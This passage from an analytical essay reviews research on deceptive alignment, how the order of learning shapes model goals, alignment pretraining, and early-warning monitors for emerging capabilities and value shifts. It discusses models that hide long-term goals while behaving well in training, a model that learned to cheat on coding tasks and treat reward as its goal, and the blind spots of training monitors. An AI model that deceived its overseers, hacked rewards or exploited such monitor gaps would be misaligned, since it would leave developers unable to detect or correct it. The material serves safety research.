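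That exclusion explains much of the gap between Wheaton's figure and Wentworth's. A model that learned to please its raters would be a failure by Wentworth's standard, but it wouldn't count against Wheaton's figure because it has no hidden long-term plan. Wentworth expects failures of roughly this kind, where the system only looks as if it is doing what people want. Wheaton's target is also much easier to meet, because the model only has to follow directions within limits rather than pursue human values as a whole.

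### Knowing a value without holding it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more cautious version of the argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He observes that current models have to understand words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early in their development, and he thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. He contrasts training with evolution, which could never have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had a concept of genetic fitness.

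Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, acknowledges that a system can understand a value without caring about it. He gives no probability. He also thinks that if we really understood how current models make decisions, their motives might well look very strange.

He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training produces a tangle of alien drives. A page on the book's website, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, addresses the head-start argument. It accepts that human data help, but only as much as correcting typos would help a million monkeys type the first act of *Hamlet*, making success astronomically more likely but still practically impossible. The page argues that an AI system would have to care about the right things in exactly the right way, and that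 learning the words for them doesn't bring it close enough.

Results from fine-tuning count against this analogy. The model that Evans's team trained on harmless facts about Hitler took on an easily recognisable character, not a random set of drives. A little training can evidently connect behaviour to a concept the model already has, which the head-start argument depends on.

But the same result shows that pretraining gives every concept a head start, including those of villains. A model that understands honesty also understands deception, and whichever fits the training examples better can end up guiding its behaviour. However, Carlsmith's answer to Yudkowsky and Soares requires only that models follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, and he thinks a model with somewhat alien motives could do this reliably enough.

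### What a model learns about its situation

Pretraining now looks more likely to produce situational awareness than Wheaton thought. Wheaton considered it unlikely because most text on the internet contains nothing about a model's own circumstances, but the base versions of Olmo 3 could already distinguish tests from conversations to some extent. Models also have a lot of text about AI to learn from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched a standard pretraining dataset for discussion of AI systems and hostile non-human minds, and their filter flagged 9.3 per cent of it. Understanding AI systems helps a model predict such text, whether or not it ever applies the information to itself.

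Wheaton also argues that deception is worthwhile only for a model with both situational awareness and long-term goals, so a slight increase in one doesn't make it worthwhile for a model that lacks the other. Gradient descent works through small changes, so he concludes that it should favour neither increase.

This reasoning may prove less than it seems to, because induction heads form even though neither of their two parts helps with induction on its own. Wheaton's case is somewhat stronger, because deception helps the model only if its goals extend past the end of training, and a small increase in both properties may bring no benefit. However, either property can also develop separately, as situational awareness does if it helps the model predict text.

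Long-term goals may also develop for separate reasons. Tice and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with automatic checks as common at leading AI companies. If a model works on a program for hundreds of steps and receives a reward only when the program passes its tests, training favours giving up something early for a better result later. Wheaton expected developers to train for longer goals eventually, but he makes a good argument that a longer task only lengthens the episode, so it gives the model no reason to care about anything afterwards. This training also comes after pretraining, so the model still learns the concept of the base goal first. It is unresolved whether a goal learned within long episodes stays limited to them once the model is in use.

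### How long a head start lasts

Long reinforcement learning creates a different problem for the argument, because it gives the model more chances to learn what the reward actually measures. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how continued training can fit a system's motives to its reward function too well, so the system exploits every error in it. Longer training therefore worsens the problem Wentworth worries about, which is that the data reveal too much.

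To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that after pretraining, a model is 1,000 times more likely to adopt the goal "do what people want" than "do whatever earns reward". Suppose also that one training example in 1,000 rewards something people don't want, and that each of these examples doubles the relative odds of the second goal.

| Training examples | Faulty examples | Odds |
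|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 to 1 for what people want |
| 5,000 | 5 | About 31 to 1 for what people want |
| 10,000 | 10 | About even |
| 20,000 | 20 | About 1,000 to 1 for whatever earns reward |

The head start has a fixed size, while the evidence against it grows as training continues. If only one example in 100,000 were faulty, the odds would become even after a million examples. The benefit of a head start therefore depends heavily on how accurate the reward is and how long training lasts. Gradient descent doesn't literally weigh goals in this way, but a real model has gone wrong in a similar direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model to cheat on coding tasks. It must have known what honesty was, yet it came to describe reward as its real goal. Having the right concept first didn't protect the model's behaviour, though Wheaton could fairly say that this isn't deceptive alignment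 as he defines it.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers stopping this kind of training early. That would preserve more of the head start but presumably make the AI somewhat less capable.

A head start could also disappear because the concept changes. With trillions of tokens to learn from, a model could first learn a simple concept of helpfulness and later replace it with one that predicts text slightly better, as grokking networks replace their memorised answers. If the new concepts didn't match the old ones, a goal defined in the old terms could become ambiguous, as it did for de Blanc's agent in the corridor. This is speculation so far. In the small Pythia models, most features that formed around step 1,000 lasted for the rest of training. But those features represented things like plural nouns, and nobody seems to have tracked a model's concept of its developers'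 wishes this way.

### Whether the order of learning matters

Every version of the argument that relies on timing assumes that what a model learns first affects what it becomes, which Hubinger calls path dependence. If path dependence is high, two training runs can produce very different models because they took different paths. If it is low, similar runs reach essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data, whatever happened early on.

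He illustrates the role of simplicity with a small example. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then has to classify the same shapes with the colours swapped. Colour and shape both fit the training data perfectly, but the network always uses colour. If training is like this, it doesn't matter which concept the model had first.

Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data, and the resulting models sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks. Reinforcement learning can also succeed in one run and fail in the next with identical settings. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, because the network always arrives at the exact algorithm in the end. He also cited Mingard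 and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as one would expect from drawing weights at random and keeping those that perform well. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were plausible, with a range of cases in between.

Later results are also mixed. The PolyPythias runs developed in much the same way, which suggests low path dependence, at least in small models during pretraining. But networks that differed only in their random seed fell into separate clusters when they had to add unusually long numbers. Even grokking is less clear-cut than Hubinger suggested, since Varma and colleagues think the result depends partly on the starting weights.

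Hubinger accepts that a capable model will understand the base goal, since he assumes that training will eventually be demanding enough to require it. In one experiment, an agent trained with a gold coin always at the edge of the screen learned to go to the edge and ignore the coin. Moving the coin around during training would correct this, and with enough such corrections a model has to learn what its trainers want. But a deceptive model also knows what they want, so this knowledge can't distinguish it from an aligned one.

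He compares two kinds of aligned model to people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about what the Bible tells him to do and studies it to find out. Wheaton in effect predicts a model like Luther, with a goal that refers to its own best understanding of what people want.

Hubinger thinks deception is likely whether path dependence is high or low. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of his talk, he argues that under high path dependence, steps towards deception bring large gains in performance, and that under low path dependence, training favours deceptive models because they are simpler. The summary calls these claims somewhat speculative. Wheaton could reply to the first that a model corrected early enough would have no rival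 goal to hide. His argument is much weaker against the second. If only simplicity matters, his order of events is irrelevant, and his case depends on whether a goal that refers to an existing concept is simpler than a deceptive one. Anyone unsure about path dependence therefore has good reason to doubt a figure as low as 1 per cent.

### Training on text about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining affects how models behave as well as what they know. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, a stage called midtraining. Only the material about AI differed between the models. One model got ordinary data, and another got data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about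 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook that the researchers had deliberately left out when they generated the documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

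| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had a large effect, even in scenarios they didn't cover. The negative documents had a much smaller one. A model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, so the model that scored 51 per cent in the table may simply have had no preference. The evidence for "self-fulfilling misalignment", the idea that stories about bad AI produce bad AI, is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence for its opposite. But removing discussion of AI lowered the scores, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm.

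It's less clear what the models learned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios in the same two-choice format, so the textbook questions are less independent than they look. A model might do well on them by learning that AI systems in stories choose the responsible-sounding option. The researchers say they measured the models' propensities rather than their ability to carry out actions, since models this small can't handle long, realistic tasks. They ran each condition once because one run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip.

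All four models then went through identical post-training, with supervised examples followed by pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the one with positive stories 9 per cent. The difference may have persisted because the safety data in post-training were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the scenarios were about deception and power. Post-training also didn't include reinforcement learning, which would be the hardest test of the head-start argument.

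After post-training, however, the model trained on negative stories did better than the one trained on ordinary data, possibly because familiarity with bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. Positive stories didn't protect models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned them on narrowly harmful data. Average scores on capability tests also fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

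The most important evidence on an early head start comes from comparing when models received positive stories. The researchers gave one model about 500 million tokens of these stories in a short extra stage at the end of base-model training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that had received about ten times as many such tokens throughout training. In the base models, late insertion had the larger effect. So the tendency depends on what the model learned from, but there's little sign that it had to learn it early. However, no model received the stories only at the beginning, which would directly test whether an early lesson lasts.

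### When to add safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing more systematically in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, although in smaller models of 1.7 billion weights. They began with harmless text and introduced safety data after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of a 600-billion-token run. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some runs, they also inserted a special marker into harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the marker in such text. A fourth group of models was trained only on harmless text.

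The best time to start depended on how the researchers used the finished model:

| Test | Safest start |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text generation | After 20 or 60 per cent |
| After instruction tuning, ordinary text generation | After 20 or 60 per cent |
| After further training on mathematics, ordinary text generation | After about 20 per cent |
| All three, with a search that avoids harmful continuations | From the beginning |

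In the search method, the model generates several continuations at once and discards the half after which it assigns the highest probability to the harmful-content marker. This uses the model's own concept of harm directly, whereas ordinary generation doesn't force the model to use it.

The models' internals fit this explanation. Sam and colleagues trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful text, and the probes worked best on models that had received safety data from the beginning, especially with the marker. Yet these models weren't the safest in ordinary use. This is fairly direct evidence that, at least among small models, the one that represents harm most clearly isn't necessarily the one least likely to cause it.

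Base models trained only on harmless text were the least safe in ordinary generation. This supports the view that a model needs to understand harm to avoid it. Sam and colleagues suggest that starting safety training later works well because the model first learns general concepts that the safety training can build on. This is close to the third step of the head-start argument, but they present it as a hypothesis and did not test it.

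Timing is also confounded with amount. The safety data always continued to the end of the run, so models that started earlier saw more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't increase steadily with the amount, so timing must matter as well. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the effect of timing alone is. Like Tice and colleagues, they had no condition in which the safety data came early and then stopped.

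### Falling back on pretrained behaviour

If pretraining gives a model lasting dispositions, later training should have trouble removing them. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims that this is the case. The paper compares models to springs and calls their tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

Their theory treats a language model as a method of compressing data, since better prediction allows shorter codes. When a little new training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset gets worse by an amount that is inversely proportional to the size of that dataset:

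$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretraining}}| \times \Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |\mathcal{D}_{\text{alignment}}| \times \Delta_{\text{alignment}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the amount of data and $\Delta$ is the loss of fit. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model loses 10,000 times as much fit to the alignment data as to the pretraining data. However, the proof assumes a particular statistical distribution and a model trained on all the data together. Developers train on one dataset after another, which gives recent data an advantage that the theory leaves out.

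Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. To test for resistance, they fine-tuned models in three stages, saved a copy after each, and then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss might also mean only that the earlier copies gave more predictable answers.

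Ji and colleagues tested for rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples deteriorated fastest at first and then levelled off. The researchers interpret the levelling off as a return to near the model's pretrained behaviour. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and was stronger in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data.

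This is suggestive, but the second round of training explicitly taught the opposite behaviour, so a fall was to be expected, and a model that starts higher has further to fall. Further training on neutral data is a cleaner test, and Tice and colleagues report that the tendencies from their pretraining stories persisted through it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples cause the most reversion when the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the answers it is being trained to give. Developers may therefore be able to reduce reversion by choosing their data carefully.

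Elasticity supports the head-start argument only if the pretrained behaviour is good. Tice and colleagues' model chose the misaligned action almost half the time after training on ordinary web text, so a return to that behaviour would be a poor result. Their positive stories are promising because they give the model better behaviour to return to.

### A head start in concepts, dispositions or goals

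There is good evidence that unsupervised training gives models an early head start on concepts. Models acquire many human concepts from pretraining, and both Wheaton and Hubinger expect a capable model to understand what its developers want. Many of the qualitative changes in a model's concepts may therefore be over before anyone trains it to act, which would make those changes less dangerous and easier to study.

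The evidence is more limited for dispositions. Pretraining data can change what a model says an AI assistant would do, and the change can survive ordinary post-training. But training on such data late in pretraining can produce the same change with a tenth of the data, so the important thing seems to be that the model sees suitable material at some point before post-training. Developers can use this finding without accepting any theory about the order of learning.

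Direct evidence about goals is scarce. None of these experiments produced a model with long-term goals, so they couldn't show whether an early concept of the base goal prevents a rival goal from forming. A better test would add positive stories only at the start of pretraining, follow it with long reinforcement learning under an imperfect reward, and compare the resulting model's behaviour with that of a model that never saw the stories. Until someone runs this test, Wheaton's ordering is a plausible reason to think deceptive alignment less likely than Hubinger does, but it can't support a probability below 1 per cent.

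## Warning signs within a training run

If developers can't rely on the order of learning to keep harmful goals or dangerous abilities from forming, they need to notice them during training, before they affect what the model does. Any such warning depends on a precursor, an internal structure that forms before the behaviour it supports. Precursors exist. Grokking networks, for example, build most of their general algorithm before the test loss falls, and models form the circuits for recalling facts while their loss is flat. It's much less clear whether someone watching the run without knowing the outcome could have used the precursor to predict the behaviour and when it would appear.

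### What makes a warning a forecast

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets a standard that most published warning signs don't meet. The forecaster sees only the part of the run that has already happened and may raise one alarm. The event is the moment when the model's behaviour first crosses a threshold that the researchers fixed in advance. The lead time is

$$t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

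An alarm gets credit only if it comes before the event, and an event with no alarm counts as a miss. A forecast should also give an interval in which the event will probably occur, and evidence of how often such intervals have been right.

A forecaster has to be tested on runs in which the event does not happen as well as runs in which it does. Otherwise, a rule that raised the alarm at step 1 of every run would look perfect, because it would never miss an event and would have the longest possible lead time. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the forecaster raises an alarm. Some of these runs merely stopped too early, so an alarm in one of them may well be correct. Howe therefore also builds runs in which the ability cannot form, for example by leaving out the training data it requires.

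Getting the order of events right isn't enough either. If the alarms in a group of runs come in the same order as the events, the rank correlation between them is 1, even if each alarm comes only one step before its event. Howe therefore reports rank correlation and lead time together. The hardest test is a blind one, in which the researcher fixes and publishes every number in the rule before training new models, then scores the rule on them once.

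### Progress measures and hindsight

Researchers usually build a progress measure after training has finished. They work out the mechanism the model learned, choose a number that reflects how much of that mechanism is present, and compute it at earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way.

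It is easy to find a precursor to a jump in hindsight. If a researcher tries twenty measures that vary at random, and each has an even chance of rising shortly before the jump, about ten will look like warnings. A progress measure can still become a real warning sign if the mechanism found in one run also forms in the next, but researchers have to test that on new runs.

A signal can also precede every event and still say little about timing. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of training examples matters. Starting from the same weights, Xu trains on batch A and then B, and separately on B and then A, and compares the results:

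$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the weights after training on the two batches in each order, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the slopes of the loss on each batch, and $\eta$ is the step size. The measure is zero if the order makes no difference and grows when the loss landscape curves. It rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 networks that learned to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in at least 14 of the 15 that learned to track nested brackets. In the slowest runs, the warning came with more than 95 per cent of the training before grokking still to go.

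The alarm step is much less useful for predicting when grokking will happen. Two of the command networks had the same step size and gave their alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Three bracket networks with the same settings gave the alarm at step 200 and grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu fits a formula that predicts the lead time almost perfectly for the command networks, but it requires the grokking time as an input, which a forecaster doesn't have. Since most alarms come very early, the lead time is nearly equal to the grokking time, so a close fit is unsurprising.

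The study also doesn't report a false-alarm rate. The alarm requires curvature to rise tenfold and reach a minimum absolute value. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature rose thirty- to fifty-fold even in networks that never grokked. Curvature may still reflect something that matters for grokking. Adding noise that increased it made the command networks grok about a third sooner, and suppressing the related part of the training updates delayed or prevented grokking.

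### Thirty runs of the same small model

The strongest prospective test so far seems to be in Howe's own preprint on induction heads. Howe is an independent author who did all the work on a single graphics card, so the models are tiny. The precursor is the previous-token head, which supplies an induction head with the information it needs.

In public checkpoints, the precursor, a previous-token head, does appear first. After about 1.07 billion training tokens, the Pythia models had a clear previous-token head but could hardly copy repeated sequences. At the next checkpoint, they could copy them. Two generations of OLMo models showed the same order. However, all five Pythia models that Howe examined made this change at about 2.1 billion tokens, presumably because they had the same batch and context sizes. Anyone who knew when one of them changed could have predicted when the others would,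 without examining their internals.

Howe therefore trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language in which passages repeat at varying distances. Another 15 models could not form induction heads, because ten saw text without repetition and five had only one layer. The alarm went off when a head's previous-token score reached 0.10. The event it was meant to predict was a clear advantage on repeated sequences at two evaluations in a row.

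The alarm came before the event in all 30 runs, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss, with the best possible threshold chosen afterwards, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. The small improvement in copying before the jump was almost uncorrelated with the jump's timing (−0.03). Howe had announced in advance that rank correlation alone would decide the comparison, and reports that choice as a mistake.

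The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the middle of that range would have missed by at most 875 steps. Howe used the first 15 runs to measure how far the rule's forecasts from the precursor tended to miss, and set intervals meant to cover 90 per cent of events. These intervals covered all of the other 15 events and were about 300 steps wide, compared with 1,750 for the full range.

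### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The first version of the rule forecast the event about 975 steps after the alarm. It worked on two kinds of new run, but Howe then changed the speed of training and broke it. Halving the step size made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to the event, which gives

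$$t_{\text{event}} \approx \frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{0.843} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

If an alarm goes off at step 5,000, the event should therefore come at about step 5,950. Howe found this pattern after the fact, so it needed a separate blind test.

| What was new in the blind test | Forecast interval | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
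| Another artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Another step size | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

None of the blocked runs in these tests set off an alarm. But the interval that adapts to the speed of training is much wider than the fixed one. For an alarm at step 5,000, it spans 1,250 steps, from 5,550 to 6,800, so having all five events fall within the interval is not a demanding test. The individual results are more convincing because all five events came at between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm step, within about 3 per cent of the forecast.

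Nobody knows why the alarm comes about five sixths of the way to the event, or whether the proportion would be the same for another ability. Howe suspects that different things the model could learn compete for training updates, which would delay the alarm and the event together, but hasn't tested this.

### Precursors that form for other reasons

Previous-token heads are useful for more than induction. Howe built a "trap language" in which the next token depends on the token before the current one, so a model benefits from a previous-token head even if nothing repeats. Ten models trained on this language had no opportunity to learn induction, but all ten formed the head and set off a false alarm, as Howe had predicted.

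The revised rule raised the alarm only when the previous-token head and an early improvement in copying appeared at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction emerged, it put the events in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Over all the experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That sounds better than it is. If the true false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance of 33 clean runs is

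$$(1-p)^{33}$$

If the true false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 33 runs is $(1-p)^{33}$. This falls below 5 per cent only when $p$ is above about 0.087, so the result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9 per cent. Only ten of the runs used the trap language, where a false alarm was most likely, and ten runs without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of up to about 26 per cent. There could also be other traps that nobody has built yet.

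Howe's earlier experiments on 466 grokking runs contain two more failures relevant to monitoring real models. One was a spectral probe, a general measure that requires neither correct answers nor a known mechanism. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms in a fresh test. Howe had altered the training of some networks to change when they grokked, and the probe mostly detected that alteration.

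The other failure involved a forecaster that combined several signals, including the overall size of the weights. On ordinary runs it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the wait for grokking, without false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. When Howe calibrated it only on ordinary runs and tested it on altered ones, it no longer gave advance warning. The alterations disturbed the signals that had kept false alarms down. Developers often change their training methods, so a monitor that worked on one model would need to be tested again on the next.

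### General measures of geometry

Howe could choose a good precursor because researchers had already worked out how induction heads form. For most abilities, nobody has worked out the mechanism, so a general measure that doesn't require knowing it would be far more useful. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) compared five such measures in networks with 405,000 to 85 million weights. Each network learned eight tasks, from copying to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. This gave 120 cases of an ability emerging, although Billa counts only about 40 as independent.

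The best measure was the effective number of dimensions in the network's activations on a particular task. On the harder tasks, it changed before the ability appeared in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the network. The local learning coefficient, which some researchers hoped would give early warning, changed at the same time as the behaviour in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other.

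To decide what came first, Billa compared the changes in each measure with the changes in performance over the whole run, which is again hindsight. As a test of prediction, Billa then checked whether the number of dimensions early in training showed which of two tasks a network would learn first:

| Pair of tasks | Correct order |
|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 88% |
| Both hard | 78% |
| Both easy | 27% |
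| Order differs between network sizes | 26% |

Random guessing would get 50 per cent. The measure did well mainly when the order of learning could be guessed from the task descriptions, such as copying before multiplication. It failed when the order differed between networks. For example, the smallest network learned addition before modular arithmetic, but one with 25 million weights learned modular arithmetic first.

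The signals for individual tasks also failed to carry over to ordinary language models. In Pythia-160M the number of dimensions changed after the ability appeared, and in Pythia-410M the results were mixed. Billa thinks this is because Pythia learns many overlapping abilities from ordinary text, whereas the small networks were trained directly on the tested tasks. The Pythia tests also had only 16 to 200 prompts each, so noise may have hidden a real signal. Howe's previous-token head, however, did appear in Pythia before the ability it was meant to predict. A specific part of a known circuit seems to be a better warning than the overall shape of the activations, at least in the one model family where researchers have tried both.

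### A signal from clusters

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, offers a general signal with a theory behind it. Yang attaches a set of prototypes to a network's activations, each of which tries to represent a cluster. They all start at the average activation. A number $\beta$, the precision, sets how narrow a cluster each prototype assumes. If the assumed clusters are wider than the spread of the activations, the prototypes have no reason to separate. They begin to separate when $\beta$ exceeds

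$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. If that variance is 4, the threshold is 0.25. The moment when a stable arrangement becomes unstable and splits is called a bifurcation, and the warning signal is the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ rising above 1. Computing it requires no correct answers.

In a network that grokked modular addition at about step 8,900, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37. Yang says a reading at step 100 therefore gives about 8,400 steps of warning before test accuracy moves. But the ratio passed 1 just as early in three networks trained without weight decay, and none of them had grokked after 50,000 steps. These were the only runs that could have revealed a false alarm for grokking, and all three produced one. Yang interprets the crossing more modestly, as the point at which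 a network becomes able to grok, and thinks weight decay eventually makes it do so.

The crossing doesn't help predict when a network will grok either. Cutting weight decay tenfold delayed grokking from 8,900 steps to about 147,000 but hardly moved the crossing. Yang's formula, in which the delay is proportional to weight decay to the power of −1.23, fits the data well. Most of the forecast therefore comes from weight decay, which the researcher knows before training starts.

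In a language model, the ratio may never cross the threshold. In Pythia-160M it starts above the threshold, because the activations vary much more in one direction than in others. Yang saw a crossing only while training a sparse autoencoder on the finished model, which is evidence about how the autoencoder develops, not the model. The signal seems more useful for detecting when a run has departed from normal. In image models trained under altered conditions, it diverged about eight epochs before accuracy did, but Yang ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds afterwards.

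### Abilities hidden from ordinary tests

Flat performance is weak evidence that a model isn't learning. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* reports that models formed internal features for carry bits before the loss fell, and calls such features "quiet" for that reason. The models saw each training example only once, so they didn't first memorise the examples, as models do in grokking. Six of the ten tasks showed a similar plateau across a range of computing budgets.

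Some quiet features would make poor precursors. In a model that added 16-digit binary numbers, removing the carry bit raised the loss from less than a billionth to about 0.03. Removing the feature for the next input digit had no effect, although it did great damage to a model that added 32-digit numbers. Many quiet features also faded after the loss fell, perhaps because the models switched to other representations. A monitor that treated a precursor's disappearance as a good sign would then have been badly wrong. The researchers also knew to look for carry bits only because people already understand how addition works.

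Tests can also lag behind learning because of the readout, the last table of weights in a model, which converts its final activations into scores for possible next words. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 of training. With the model's own readout, "is" scored higher than "are". With the readout from the end of training applied to the same activation, "are" scored higher. The model already had information that the noun was plural, but its readout couldn't yet use it properly.

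They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between what a probe could detect and what the model could output, with little effect on the final loss. So the lead time of an internal warning depends partly on a training setting that has nothing to do with when the model learns the underlying information. They ran each small model only once. The effect occurs early in training, but so do many of the best-known transitions.

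*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tries to reveal hidden progress without finding a mechanism. It applies reinforcement learning to a copy of a checkpoint and measures how much the copy improves. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2-7B gained only 0.4 percentage points on arithmetic word problems when rewarded for correct answers. After 3,896 billion tokens, it still solved only 2.5 per cent of the problems before reinforcement learning, but the same kind of training raised its score by 79.5 points. Random rewards added only 4.3 points, so the correct feedback mattered. A developer who tested only the unmodified checkpoint would have thought the ability was almost absent. The test measures how easily further training can bring out an ability, but it doesn't show when the ability would appear in the original run.

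### How much of this applies to safety

Barez and colleagues judge that prospective forecasting of broader, safety-relevant transitions remains underdeveloped, and that early-warning signals need prospective tests before anyone relies on them. Howe ran prospective tests, but only for one harmless ability, whose mechanism researchers had known since 2022, and only in two-layer models. Howe published the forecasting rules before scoring them, but in a personal repository, and no outside body checked the process.

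A leading developer would face harder conditions because it usually trains its largest model only once. It can't calibrate an interval on 30 identical runs, and it has no versions in which the dangerous ability is impossible. Howe suggests that developers build a library of such blocked runs, which is probably the paper's most practical idea. They could build it with smaller models, but would then have to show that the false-alarm rate also holds for the large one. Even a reliable alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. Barez and colleagues recommend deciding on acceptable limits and a response, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint, before training starts. They found no published system that does all of this at scale.

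### What would warn of a change in values

Shifts in values have no known equivalent of the previous-token head. The nearest candidates are persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Barez and colleagues report that changes of character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the matching vector. Comparing the training data with the vector beforehand can also flag examples that would cause the change. They also describe a study by Abahana and colleagues in which a model predicted future reward hacking from signs such as a loss of variety in the answers, with an AUROC of 0.82. The result is promising, but the AUROC alone doesn't give the lead time or the false-alarm rate.

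A persona vector could easily fail in the way the previous-token head failed in the trap language. If a developer fine-tunes a model to write convincing villains for novels, the model needs a good representation of malice, so its activations may move far along the malice vector even though its own behavior stays the same. Anyone who proposes the vector as an alarm should test it on models like this one.

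Finding suitable blocked runs is also harder for values. Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment by removing persona directions throughout fine-tuning, but an alarm based on those same directions would be unlikely to go off in such a run, so a run without an alarm would be weak evidence that the method avoids false alarms. Insecure code with an educational purpose closely resembles the harmful data, but Nadaf found at least as much misalignment with it as with the original. Researchers using it as a control would have to check that the shift was absent before counting an alarm as false.

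That check may be impossible in the most dangerous case. If a model comes to favour a different outcome but behaves well throughout training, nobody records an event, and a correct alarm counts as a false one. Researchers could begin with models that they have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal, so that they already know the goal is there. They would then have to assume that a goal that forms by accident has the same precursor.

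The reinforcement-learning test suggests another approach that doesn't require a known mechanism. A developer could give copies of successive checkpoints the same small amount of harmful fine-tuning and measure how far their behaviour shifts. If the shift was much larger than it had been a few checkpoints earlier, something relevant would have changed inside the model, even if its ordinary behaviour looked the same. This would show that the model's values had become easier to change, but not whether the planned training would change them.

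## Forecasts from smaller models and from the data

Developers could use smaller models or the training data to forecast phase shifts before a training run begins, rather than waiting for warning signs during the run. They already forecast total pretraining loss this way, because it falls very regularly as models and datasets grow. Single abilities are much harder to forecast, possibly because of how the total loss is made up.

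### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or an algorithm, and a model either has it or lacks it. Learning a common quantum lowers the loss more than learning a rare one, so models should learn the common ones first.

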